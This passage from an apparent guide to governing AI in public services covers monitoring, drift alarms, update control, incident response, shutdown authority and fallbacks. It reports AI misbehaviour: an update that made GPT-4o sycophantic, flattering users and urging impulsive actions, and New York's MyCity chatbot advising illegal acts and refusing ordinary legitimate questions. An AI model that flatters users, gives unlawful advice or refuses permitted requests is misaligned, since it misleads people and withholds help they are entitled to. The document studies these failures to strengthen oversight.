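Someone must still be able to handle cases the software was not built for. Suppose an applicant's employer paid two months' wages on the same day, so she appears to earn twice what she declared. An office can write an exception for this problem once it knows about it, but it cannot write exceptions for every unusual situation in advance. Without a reviewer, she would have to wait for an investigation or an appeal before anyone considered her explanation. The child protection trial suggests that reviewers' judgement can do real good, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff in another US child protection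 agency overrode many erroneous scores.

Green accepts a role for human judgement, but he wants agencies to publish evidence that their form of review works and to win public approval before they use the algorithm. Walter (2023) similarly argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show it fails to prevent harm. Discretion is valuable in unusual cases, which is a reason to give reviewers time and information, but it does not justify using a model that makes more routine errors than they can correct.

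The benefits office could test its own review process on past applications with known outcomes, comparing staff alone, the model alone, and staff with the model, with staff held to the time limits they would face in practice. If staff with the model did no better than staff alone, the office would have little reason to use it. If they did better only with 20 minutes per case, the manager who approves the release should also have to approve the 11 reviewers needed to allow that time.

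## Monitoring a live system and controlling updates

Reviewers see one case at a time, so they can easily miss a fault that makes the whole system slightly worse. After launch, the benefits office in our example needs figures that would reveal such a fault and a rule for when to act on them. It also has to control changes to the model, because its test results apply only to the version it tested.

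### What to measure after launch

The quickest signals reveal little about whether decisions are right, and the most reliable ones take weeks or months.

| Signal | How soon it changes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Make-up of incoming applications | Same day | Whether the change makes the model less accurate |
| Share of flags that reviewers override | Same day | Whether the overrides are right |
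| Helpline calls | Days | The cause of the confusion, and people who don't call |
| Abandoned applications | Days to weeks | Why people stopped |
| Complaints | Weeks | People who don't complain |
| Accuracy on a random sample of decisions | Weeks | Rare faults, and people who never applied |
| Successful appeals | Months | People who don't appeal |

The office should break these figures down by group where it can, and look for people missing from them. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, which lists Australia's mandatory monitoring criteria, suggests checking whether some groups are not using the system at all. It also suggests that interviewing users and watching them at work can reveal more than surveys. A participant in workshops held by the US standards institute NIST similarly warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy (Rao, Keller and colleagues,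 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

### Refused applicants who give up

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 200 people a week, and 40 of them appeal and win. The other 160 borrow money or go without, and their files look just like those of people the office was right to refuse. If a fault raised the number of wrong refusals to 300 a week but also discouraged people from appealing, so that still only 40 appealed and won, the appeal figures would not change.

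Health insurance in the US shows how many wrong decisions appeals can miss. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, part of the public programme for older people, refused 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.5% of these refusals, but 80.7% of the appeals succeeded, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Appeals therefore reversed about 9% of all refusals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate can't be applied to the other refusals. But if even one in five of those was wrong, appeals missed nearly 18% of all refusals, about twice as many as they corrected.

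An agency can find some of these people by investigating a random sample of refusals. The US unemployment insurance system does this every week in every state, with at least 150 cases a year for each of three types of refusal. Investigators reread the file and also interview people again, because the file may lack the fact that would have changed the decision. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of refusals over the previous ten years were improper.

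The sample can also help locate the cause. In Georgia, about 35% of refusals for insufficient earnings were improper in 2023, compared with 11% nationally. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors investigators found in these Georgia cases.

The office should count wrong decisions separately from faulty letters and procedures. In the US food assistance programme, SNAP, 44.5% of refusals, terminations and suspensions had some error in the 2023 fiscal year, but the decision itself was wrong in only 17%, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. The overall error rate was 43.81% the next year. States face penalties for payment errors but get no reward for ensuring access, and the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) argues that this imbalance leads them to turn eligible people away.

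Sampling is slow because each week adds only a few cases. Suppose the benefits office reinvestigates 50 refusals a week at three hours each, which takes four staff. If 10% of refusals are wrong, one week's sample measures that rate only to within about 8 percentage points. Thirteen weeks' samples, or 650 cases, measure it to within about 2.3 points. The office therefore also needs faster signals, even though they are less reliable.

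### Setting an alarm

The office normally loses an average of 40 appeals a week, but the number varies by chance. For a count of independent events, the standard deviation, which measures the typical size of this variation, is the square root of the average, or about 6 in this case. Most weeks will have between 28 and 52 lost appeals, which is within two standard deviations of the average. A week with 60 is more than three standard deviations above the average. Chance alone would produce 60 or more about once in ten years, so the office should open an inquiry.

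A lower alarm threshold would catch problems sooner but waste more time on false alarms. If the office set it at 50, chance would trigger the alarm nearly four times a year. The number of false alarms grows with the number of figures the office watches. With 20 figures and a threshold equivalent to 60 on each, staff would face about two false alarms a year. With the equivalent of 50, they would face more than 70 and would probably stop taking them seriously.

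Appeals are not fully independent of one another, because one advice charity may file ten on the same day, or a tribunal may clear a backlog. The office should therefore check how much the weekly count has varied in the past. If the standard deviation was 9, the alarm should be set at about 67. The office should also investigate an unusually low count, since a fall to 20 might mean that people have given up appealing.

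Lost appeals also reflect old decisions. If appeals take 12 weeks, and lost appeals jump to 60 because wrong refusals have risen from 200 to 300 a week, the office will have wrongly refused about 1,200 extra people before the first alarm. It should record appeals by the date of the original decision and the model version in use at the time, or it may blame the wrong version.

Automated checks on incoming data are faster, but they can produce constant false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing had changed. One popular measure, the Population Stability Index, sorts each feature's values into bands and compares the share in each band with past data. At a common setting, it raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on fewer than two days with 200 cases a day. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, also common, raised almost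 no false alarms at any daily number of cases and detected large shifts well.

### Slow drift

An alarm at 60 is good at catching sudden jumps but slow to catch smaller rises. If the average rose from 40 lost appeals a week to 50, each week would have only about a 9% chance of reaching 60, and the alarm would take 11 weeks on average to go off. The office can catch such a rise sooner with a running total. Each week it adds the number of lost appeals minus 45, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. At the normal level, the total stays close to zero. At 50 lost appeals a week, it grows by about five a week, so an alarm at 25 would go off after about six weeks.

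Drift can also go undetected when the baseline shifts with it. Suppose the average number of lost appeals per week rises by one every two weeks, and the office compares each week with the previous two months. After a year the average has risen from 40 to 66, but no single week looks unusual next to the recent ones. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating alarms monthly or quarterly and after major changes. This is sensible for seasonal patterns, but the office should also keep comparing its results with the fixed acceptance thresholds it set before launch.

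Setting a drift alarm means balancing missed drift against false alarms. In simulations for *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), a monitor with a short observation period and a strict trigger detected weak drift only 7% of the time. With a period three times as long and a looser trigger, it detected 93%, though longer periods brought more false alarms. The simulations used a sudden change, so they are a poor guide to gradual drift.

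A method in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) detected a gradually spreading drift 96% of the time, but with an average delay of 1,919 observations. The benefits office receives that many applications in a day. But if the method needed the correct answer for each application, and the office rechecked only 50 cases a week, the delay would be about 38 weeks.

Sometimes staff can anticipate drift without statistics. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may perform poorly on long COVID cases. When a rule changes or a large employer closes, the office could immediately check a sample of the affected applications instead of waiting for an alarm.

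### Harm to small groups

Suppose 5% of applicants have limited English, and the office normally loses 40 appeals a week, two of them to this group. If a fault raises the group's number to six, the total rises only to 44, which is well within its normal range, so the alarm does not go off.

The group's own weekly count is more revealing, although six in one week could still be chance. If the office monitored ten groups of this size, at least one would reach six by chance in about 15% of weeks. Over four weeks, though, the group's normal count is eight, and the new rate would bring it to about 24, which would almost never happen by chance.

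Data checks are also unreliable with small numbers. This group makes about 100 applications a day, and in Singh's simulation the Population Stability Index raised false alarms on 29 days out of 30 with batches of that size. Checking a week's 500 applications together would avoid nearly all of these false alarms. Appeals will still not reveal the harm if people in the group rarely appeal, so the office should include extra cases from small groups in its sample of refusals and adjust for the extra cases when it calculates the overall rate.

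CDDO's reference model requires a pause if no one acts on a drift alert for more than one monitoring cycle. It does not specify the length of a cycle, so a department that monitors quarterly could take three months or more to reach the required pause.

### Why an update is a release

Even a small change can make earlier test results unreliable. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, to keep answers short. The model did not change, and several weeks of internal tests had found no problem. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. If a benefits agency edits its chatbot's instructions to make answers shorter, the chatbot could likewise leave out an exception that some claimants need to know about.

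CDDO distinguishes five types of update and sets checks for each risk tier:

| Update | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or settings | Colleague's review and a log entry | Review and a rerun of standard tests | Approval by a change board, then a canary release | As R3, plus a rollback rehearsal and respect for periods when changes are banned |
| Retraining | Comparison with the old results | Rerun of the evaluation | Full evaluation and expert review | Independent validation, with provision for external audit |
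| New version of the agency's own model | Version number and list of changes | Rerun of the evaluation and a service check | Canary release with a kill switch | Quarterly recertification |
| Supplier changes the model | Notice to the owner | Standard tests and a check for new bias | Pause, validate again and update the public record | Halt until validation and sign-off by the senior responsible owner |
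| Knowledge base | Spot check | Comparison of unsupported claims | Expert panel and factual check | Experts, independent evaluation and an audit of citations |

A chatbot's knowledge base is the set of documents it searches for answers. An editor who replaces a page about benefit rates changes the service's answers, just as an engineer who replaces the model does, but the editor may not think of it as a software change.

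Some entries in the table are hard to apply. For a new version at R4, CDDO says only that quarterly recertification "supersedes". Taken literally, this would let the riskiest systems skip the canary release required at R3, so a department should do both the recertification and the canary release. CDDO also bans silent updates at every tier and presumes that a service will pause after any supplier change until it has passed new tests, but at R1 the only requirement in the table is to notify the owner.

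### Can agencies pause when a supplier changes the model?

An agency can follow this rule only if it knows about the change. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, Australia's deployment standard says agencies should understand how automatic model updates would affect a live system, including whether they can turn them off. Keeping the service on one model version prevents unexpected changes only temporarily, because suppliers eventually retire old versions.

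Suppose the benefits office's supplier gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model. The office needs two weeks for offline tests, then four weeks with 5% of applications and four with 25%, because complaints take about four weeks to arrive. That is 70 days, so the supplier would retire the old model ten days before the office had finished. The office could avoid the gap by starting when the new model comes out instead of waiting for the retirement notice, or by negotiating a longer notice period. Suppliers' rapid releases still make this demanding, and Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants named the pace of releases as a barrier to monitoring.

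Agencies sometimes get hardly any notice that they must stop using a tool. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. Defense One (2026) reported that the State Department removed Claude from its internal AI platform and asked staff who had built custom assistants on it to move to another company's tool by 6 March. A week might be long enough to rerun a set of standard tests, which is roughly what the UK model would require for staff productivity tools at R2, but it would be too short for the benefits office's staged release.

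In June, Anthropic disabled its two newest models for all users after a White House directive barred foreign nationals from using them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). An agency that had built a service on one of those models could not have kept using it while testing a replacement.

Pausing by default is therefore realistic mainly for a service that can run without AI during the tests. The benefits office could do so because its staff still make the decisions, though they would find fewer of the 300 applications that need investigation. An agency that has cut the staff who used to do the work will be under pressure to approve the new model quickly, however strict its written rule.

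### Faults that suppliers' own tests missed

Suppliers can also make a model worse without knowing it. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in its ChatGPT assistant, sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

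OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released a sycophantic model update. The offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the positive results. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. The episode lasted about five days.

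A public chatbot could pass its tests in the same misleading way. A claimant who hopes she does not have to report a new job may rate an answer highly because it agrees with her, and then have to repay the overpaid benefits. An agency should therefore treat user ratings as one of the fast, indirect signals and not let them outweigh experts' doubts about accuracy.

Anthropic took longer to correct three infrastructure bugs later that year. The first appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more followed in late August, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the first bug much worse, and in its peak hour on 31 August it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

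According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's usual precautions included a canary release, but its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company deployed a fix for the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after it appeared, and finished correcting its own platform on 16 September. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the matter as resolved on 17 September.

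Here too, a low overall rate could hide harm concentrated on a few users, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there as well. In a benefits service, the same few claimants might have received poor answers throughout a conversation while everyone else saw nothing wrong.

No rule about supplier notices would have helped an agency with these faults, because the supplier had not knowingly changed the model's behaviour. An agency can look for such faults by sending a fixed set of test questions to the live system every day. If it sent 500 questions and half of all misrouted requests produced a wrong answer, a misrouting rate of 0.8% would cause two extra errors, which are easy to mistake for chance. A rate of 16% would cause 40, enough to raise an alarm the same day. Daily tests would therefore have caught the fault at its worst but probably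 not in its first three weeks.

Reports from users and staff can fill part of that gap if the agency can connect them to a cause. Anthropic knew that complaints had increased but had no clear way to link them to its recent changes. It had the same difficulty in spring 2026, when it took 34 days to reverse a change to Claude Code's default settings and 15 days to fix a bug that made it forgetful. The benefits office should keep a dated log of every change to the model, its instructions, the letters, the benefit rules and the staffing, and attach the version number to each complaint. If helpline calls suddenly rise, staff can check what changed in the days before.

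## Responding to an incident

When an alarm goes off at the benefits office, or an advice charity reports that the model is flagging the wrong people, staff have to act before they know the cause. This is much easier if the office has already written down the steps and who may take each one.

### The steps and who takes them

1. Receive the report. Staff, claimants, charities and the supplier all use one address, and a duty officer reads everything sent there the same day.
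2. Judge severity. The duty officer picks a level from a written scale and revises it as evidence arrives.
3. Contain. The duty officer limits the harm, if necessary by switching the model off.
4. Preserve evidence. The technical lead saves the logs, the model version, its settings and the affected applications exactly as the model received them.
5. Notify. The duty officer tells the senior responsible owner, the legal team, the supplier, and the reviewers and helpline staff who deal with the consequences. The legal team decides whether the law requires a report to an outside authority.
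6. Tell the public. The head of the agency approves the statement.
7. Diagnose. An incident lead from outside the project team looks for the cause, with the project team's help.
8. Restore. The owner and the assurance board both have to agree before the model returns.
9. Review. Someone who neither built nor ran the system leads the review and reports to the head of the agency.

Steps 3 and 4 can conflict, because a rollback may overwrite the faulty version before anyone saves a copy. The technical lead should save a copy first if that takes ten minutes, but containment should come first if it takes a day. In a cyber-attack, investigators sometimes leave an intruder active to learn more. A benefits office has less reason to let a fault continue, because it can run the saved applications through the faulty version later without affecting anyone.

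### The power to switch off

The project's sponsor, the manager who argued for the model and promised its savings, should be able to stop it, but nobody else should need the sponsor's permission to do so. A sponsor who stops the model has to admit a problem and give up some of the savings, while claimants bear the harm if it keeps running. Even an honest sponsor may be slow to act, because early evidence is usually ambiguous and people heavily invested in a project tend to see ambiguity as a reason to wait.

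The sponsor also knows the system well, and a nervous duty officer might stop a useful service over a single complaint. NIST's current guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), notes that system owners may have valuable insights into priorities. The duty officer can phone the sponsor for those insights without giving the sponsor a veto. The office can also limit the duty officer's pause to two working days, after which the agency head decides whether to extend it.

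NIST's guide advises organisations to state in their policy which roles may disconnect or shut down technology, and notes that leaders may keep that decision for themselves when a service is critical. A benefits office whose leader keeps the decision needs a named deputy for evenings and holidays, or no one will have the authority to shut the system down when the leader is away.

### A severity scale

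Nelson and colleagues warn against handling incidents in the order they arrive, because staff are limited. A scale for public services could look like this:

| Level | Harm | Examples | Contain within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Critical | Danger to life or health, or loss of essential income for many people | A health chatbot advises someone with chest pain to wait; a benefits system stops thousands of payments | One hour |
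| 2. Serious | Lost money, rights or liberty that is hard to restore | A model wrongly delays payments to one group; a chatbot gives illegal advice about evictions | The same day |
| 3. Moderate | Limited loss that staff can easily reverse | A model puts applications in the wrong queue for a day | Three working days |
| 4. Minor | Inconvenience | A chatbot links to an old page that redirects to the right one | The next planned update |

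The duty officer should choose the level by the worst harm that is plausible on the evidence so far, because confirming the actual harm could take weeks. The officer should rate a near miss by the harm it nearly caused. If a clerk happens to catch a batch of letters that would have stopped 3,000 payments, that is a Level 1 incident even though nobody lost anything, because the same fault could recur and go unnoticed.

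The number of people affected should also count towards an incident's severity level, but only to raise it. One person wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match is a serious incident, however many other matches were correct.

### Choosing how to contain the harm

A rollback is suitable when a fault began soon after an update and the old version worked well. It won't help if the applicants or the rules have changed, or if the old version has the same fault. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for companies that develop the most advanced models, therefore includes the option of withdrawing earlier versions as well.

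Restricting what the system may do works well when the fault has clear limits. For example, staff can stop a chatbot from answering questions about housing law, or let an agent fill in forms but not submit them. O'Brien, Ee and Williams list many such restrictions, including limits on who may use a model, how often, for what purposes and with which other software. Staff may misjudge how far the fault extends, however, and the system will then continue to cause harm in areas they haven't restricted.

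Sending cases to staff works if staff can recognise the error and have time to look for it. The benefits office's four reviewers already check 242 flags a day, which leaves only about seven and a half minutes for each. Another 100 cases a day would cut that to just over five minutes, so the office would need to add staff or let the cases wait.

Full shutdown is best when the possible harm is severe, when nobody can tell which cases are affected, or when an attacker may control the system. In one of the framework's invented scenarios, a company decides against keeping its model available to trusted customers during an attack, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

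Stopping a useful system also does harm. Suppose 300 applications a week need investigation, and the benefits office's staff find 120 of them on their own and 240 with the model's help. A week's shutdown would leave 120 more cases unfound, but the office could look for them afterwards. If the faulty model were wrongly delaying 100 payments a week, some of those claimants would miss their rent, and paying them later would not undo that. In that case, the office should switch the model off. The balance is different for a system that only grants benefits, like the one VA uses for survivors' claims. Switching it off would make about 155 eligible families a week wait for a member of staff, so having staff check each grant before payment might do less harm.

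O'Brien, Ee and Williams expect companies to become less willing to withdraw a model as more services depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many users relied on either. An agency can keep shutdown feasible by maintaining a manual process and listing in advance the people whose cases staff should take first.

### Why AI incidents are harder to diagnose

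A model that wrongly flags an application still produces a score in the usual format and at the usual speed, so the technical dashboards show nothing wrong, whereas ordinary software often fails with an error message or a blank screen. A caseworker or claimant is therefore more likely than automated monitoring to notice the problem first.

The error may also not recur when an engineer tests for it. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a particular question one time in ten. An engineer who asks it once has a 90% chance of seeing a harmless answer and might close the report. To have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, the engineer would need to ask 29 times. Small changes in wording can also change the answer, so the office needs the claimant's exact words, the full answer and the time, rather than just a helpline note that "the chatbot got it wrong".

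The cause may lie with the supplier, as it did when faults in Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse in 2025. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, the organisation using the AI may need to disable affected applications and coordinate with its provider, while the provider may need to retrain the model or return to a version known to be safe. An agency can disable an application before it knows the cause, but it may struggle to find the cause if the supplier doesn't reply. The contract should therefore name a contact who is always available, set a time limit for replies and require the supplier to keep the relevant logs. It should also state whether the supplier may switch off the service without asking, because if so, the agency will need its fallback ready.

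### What current guidance covers

Much of the official guidance concerns attacks. NIST's guide covers only cybersecurity events, and all seven of its example incidents involve an attacker. The factors it suggests for ranking incidents include who the attacker is and how far the attack has progressed, but not how many members of the public have lost money or rights. The guide is still useful for its advice on roles, evidence and communication. The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which the US cyber-defence agency CISA and its partners published in January 2025, is narrower and mainly explains how organisations can voluntarily share information about weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them.

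Australia's definition fits public services better. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* defines an incident under the government's AI policy as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm, such as injury, a breach of legal obligations or damage to property or communities. An incident doesn't have to involve an attacker. The harm must have happened, however, so near misses count only if an agency chooses to include them, which the policy allows.

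The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 39*, part of Australia's technical standard, requires agencies to give each incident a severity level, look for its root cause and keep detailed logs. It leaves each agency to decide the levels, the time limits and who may switch a system off. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that a later addendum on AI agents leaves the standard's existing requirements in place, so they apply to agents too.

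O'Brien, Ee and Williams divide the response into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, a process inspired by NIST's 2012 guide. NIST has since replaced the cycle in that guide, explaining that organisations used to recover from most incidents within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. They should therefore often share lessons during an incident instead of waiting until it is over, according to NIST. For a benefits office, this could mean warning reviewers on the first day about a pattern of wrong flags.

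None of this guidance shows which responses work best. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 media reports of AI incidents and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. It did not measure whether organisations carried out those responses or whether any of them reduced harm. The case for the steps above therefore depends more on experience in cybersecurity and reasoning about incentives than on measured results.

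### Telling people

Staff who deal with the public should hear about an incident first. If the benefits office withdraws its model at noon, reviewers need to know that the morning's flags may be wrong, and helpline staff need to know what to tell callers.

The agency should issue a public statement without waiting for a diagnosis. The statement can say in plain words what went wrong, who may be affected, what they should do and when the next update will come. An early statement may be partly wrong, and it may worry people whose cases are fine. But without one, claimants may assume that a faulty decision was right and miss the deadline to ask for a review.

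Agencies are often tempted to deny an incident. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong harm by blocking or delaying the information that regulators, courts and the public need in order to act. Without admitting legal liability, an agency can instead confirm that it has received reports and has paused the system while it investigates.

### Restoring the service and reviewing the incident

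Even after the office finds a likely cause, the model should stay off until the fixed version passes the office's standard tests and handles the saved applications correctly. The fixed version should then go through a canary release like any other update. Pressure to skip these steps will be strongest when staff are struggling with extra work, so the owner should not be able to restart the model alone.

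Investigators should establish when the first sign appeared, who saw it and why nobody acted sooner. If they blame only a careless reviewer, they have probably stopped too early. They should also identify which test should have caught the fault, and add the failed cases to that test. Each change needs a named person and a date.

### A four-day fault at the benefits office

Suppose the supplier's update makes the illustrative model misread the payslips of some people who are paid weekly, so it wrongly flags 20 more applications a day. The daily number of flags rises from about 242 to 262, but it normally varies by about 15, so no alarm goes off.

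| Time | Event | Applications processed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, start of day | The office releases the update to all applications | 0 |
| Tuesday, midday | A reviewer clears three similar wrong flags but doesn't report them | 3,000 |
| Wednesday, midday | An advice charity emails a shared inbox | 5,000 |
| Thursday, midday | The duty officer reads the email, finds the pattern and rates the incident as Level 2 | 7,000 |
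| Thursday, end of day | The technical lead saves the evidence and completes the rollback | 8,000 |

The faulty version has handled 8,000 applications and wrongly flagged 80 extra people. Until the office knows the cause, it has to treat all 8,000 as possibly affected and decide which to re-examine.

Most of the delay came before the duty officer knew about the fault. If the reviewer had reported the pattern on Tuesday and the duty officer had taken the same half-day to act, the fault would have affected 4,000 applications. If the rollback had required the sponsor's approval, and the sponsor had been away until Friday afternoon, it would have affected 10,000.

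At a 5% share, the canary release would have handled 400 applications in four days and produced about four extra wrong flags. But one wrong flag a day is harder to notice than 20, so the fault might have lasted longer. If the office had taken 16 working days to find it, the canary release would have handled 1,600 applications, a fifth of the full release's 8,000. It would have reached 8,000 only after 80 working days, or 16 weeks.

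### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. On 29 March 2024, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that the chatbot was encouraging people to break the law. According to its answers, employers could take a cut of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants on rental assistance. Quartz pointed out that turning away such tenants had been illegal since 2008, with some exceptions.

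The city kept the chatbot online but changed the page to describe it more prominently as "a beta product" and to warn users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* reports that the chatbot told reporters they could use it for professional business advice. Days after the first report, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) described new errors, in which the chatbot suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment and that a restaurant could serve cheese a rat had bitten.

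The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would accept. In March 2025 it extended the chatbot from business rules to city services in general, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* (2025) on the MyCity system.

By summer 2025 the chatbot was refusing legitimate questions about rubbish collection, business licences and cash assistance, saying it only had information about city government. Auditors for the New York City Comptroller asked whether a restaurant could leave its rubbish five feet from the property line. The chatbot declined to answer, then gave a detailed reply when they asked again. It also failed to answer a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but answered when they wrote "5 year old kid". The auditors warned that such failures could particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited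 English.

The city's technology office put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%, but the auditors found that the office had left some questions out of the calculation. Counting every question, they put accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7% in August 2025. The office also reported negative feedback of about 2.25%. In July and August, 70 people rated an answer, and 50 of them (71%) rated it badly. Those 50 bad ratings equal about 2.3% of the roughly 2,200 questions, so the office seems to have counted everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. The 71% may overstate the failure rate, because unhappy users may be more likely to leave a rating.

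On 19 December 2025 the office rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations, including one to test the chatbot by trying to make it fail. It replied that it already did this, and as evidence it supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023. It also accused the auditors of relying on isolated examples. Officials told the auditors that they had no plans to move the chatbot out of beta.

The Comptroller published the audit on 30 December. Early in 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had suggested the cut after reading the press coverage. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, about 22 months after the first report of illegal advice, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*. The shutdown therefore resulted from a change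 of mayor and a budget gap, not an incident procedure.

### Would live use have improved it?

Mayor Eric Adams, whose administration launched the chatbot, defended leaving it online. "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done," he said, and he described the alternative as running away from the technology. An adviser compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that became more accurate over time. Engadget reported that the technology office also said the site clearly marked the chatbot as a pilot and encouraged users to check its answers.

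This defence is partly right. Real users ask questthat testers do not think of, and GOV.UK Chat became more accurate over its trials with the public. Some of MyCity's answers improved too. But nobody published a comparable accuracy figure for March 2024, so the size of any improvement is unknown. About two years after the launch, the auditors were still getting inconsistent answers.

Live use improves a system only if the operator notices the errors. The technology office's weekly report for August 2025 recorded no inconsistent answers, although the auditors found some by repeating a question. User ratings could not make up for this, because a landlord may be pleased to be wrongly told that he can refuse a tenant with a housing voucher, and the tenant never sees the conversation.

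The defence also doesn't justify leaving the known errors in public view. Once the city had the reporters' questions, it could have used them to test new versions privately. In the meantime, it could have blocked questions about housing and employment law and sent people to official pages, while still answering simpler questions about permits. That would have inconvenienced some users, but a wrong answer about employment or housing law could lead a worker to lose her job or a tenant to lose his home. On the scale above, the March 2024 reports would have been a Level 2 incident, with containment due the same day.

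After New York took the chatbot down, there were still gaps in how the city managed its other AI systems. In August 2026 a state audit found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations made in 2023, when the state comptroller criticised its agencies' "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

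## Keeping the service running without the AI

An agency can switch off a faulty AI system quickly only if it has another way to serve people. US federal rules require a fail-safe for high-impact AI, but each agency still has to choose one that suits its service. It should make that choice before release, because it will not have time to train staff or test a second model during an incident.

### Kinds of fallback

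| Fallback | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Previous version of the model | A bad update | The supplier has retired that version or is unavailable |
| A second supplier's model | An outage at one supplier, or a withdrawn model | Both suppliers fail together, or nobody has tested the second model |
| Fixed rules | Simple cases that the law defines exactly | A case is unusual, or the law has changed since someone wrote the rules |
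| Staff decisions | Cases that need judgement | More cases arrive than staff can decide |
| Reduced service | A shortage of staff, who then take only urgent cases | Nobody can tell which cases are urgent, or the outage lasts so long that most become urgent |
| Automatic continuation of payments | People who already receive a benefit | Someone is applying for the first time, or has lost a job since the last payment |

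Most agencies will need several of these fallbacks at once. The benefits office in the example could continue existing payments automatically, use fixed rules to approve the simplest applications, and have staff decide urgent cases first.

A second supplier provides less protection than it seems. Suppose each supplier's model is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the two failed independently, both would be down together for less than an hour a year. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime came from a shared cause, such as a cloud company that both use, they would be down together for about nine hours. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed simultaneously in September 2026.

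The right fallback also depends on why a model is unavailable. When the US government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools in February 2026, switching to an older Claude model would not have helped, because the order covered the whole company. In June, Anthropic disabled only its two newest models, so an agency that had kept an older one ready could have gone back to it. The benefits office needs a second supplier in case it loses access to all of one company's models, and a previous version of its model in case it loses only the current one.

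Either backup has to meet the same acceptance thresholds as the main model. Instructions written for one model can work badly with another, so the office should rerun its standard tests on the backup whenever it changes those instructions. It could also send the backup a small share of live cases to confirm that the connection and the contract still work.

### Pay or withhold

When an AI system is off, or its output on a case is uncertain, the agency needs a default until a person can decide. The choice of default determines who bears the risk of error.

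| Situation | Possible default | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|
| An existing payment is due | Keep paying | Taxpayers, or the claimant if the agency later demands the money back |
| The system was about to impose a penalty | Do not impose it | Taxpayers |
| A new application arrives | Withhold until someone decides, with advances for people in hardship | Eligible applicants |
| A claimant changes bank details | Pay into the old account until someone confirms the change | Claimants who have closed the old account |
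| A person asks for an emergency shelter bed | Admit for the night | People who arrive after the shelter is full |
| A health chatbot cannot assess a symptom | Refer to a nurse | Other patients, who wait longer |

Suppose 10,000 people are each scheduled to receive £400 in a week when the benefits office cannot check who still qualifies, and 3% of them no longer do. Paying everyone would send £120,000 to the 300 people who no longer qualify, while paying no one would withhold £3.88 million from the 9,700 who do.

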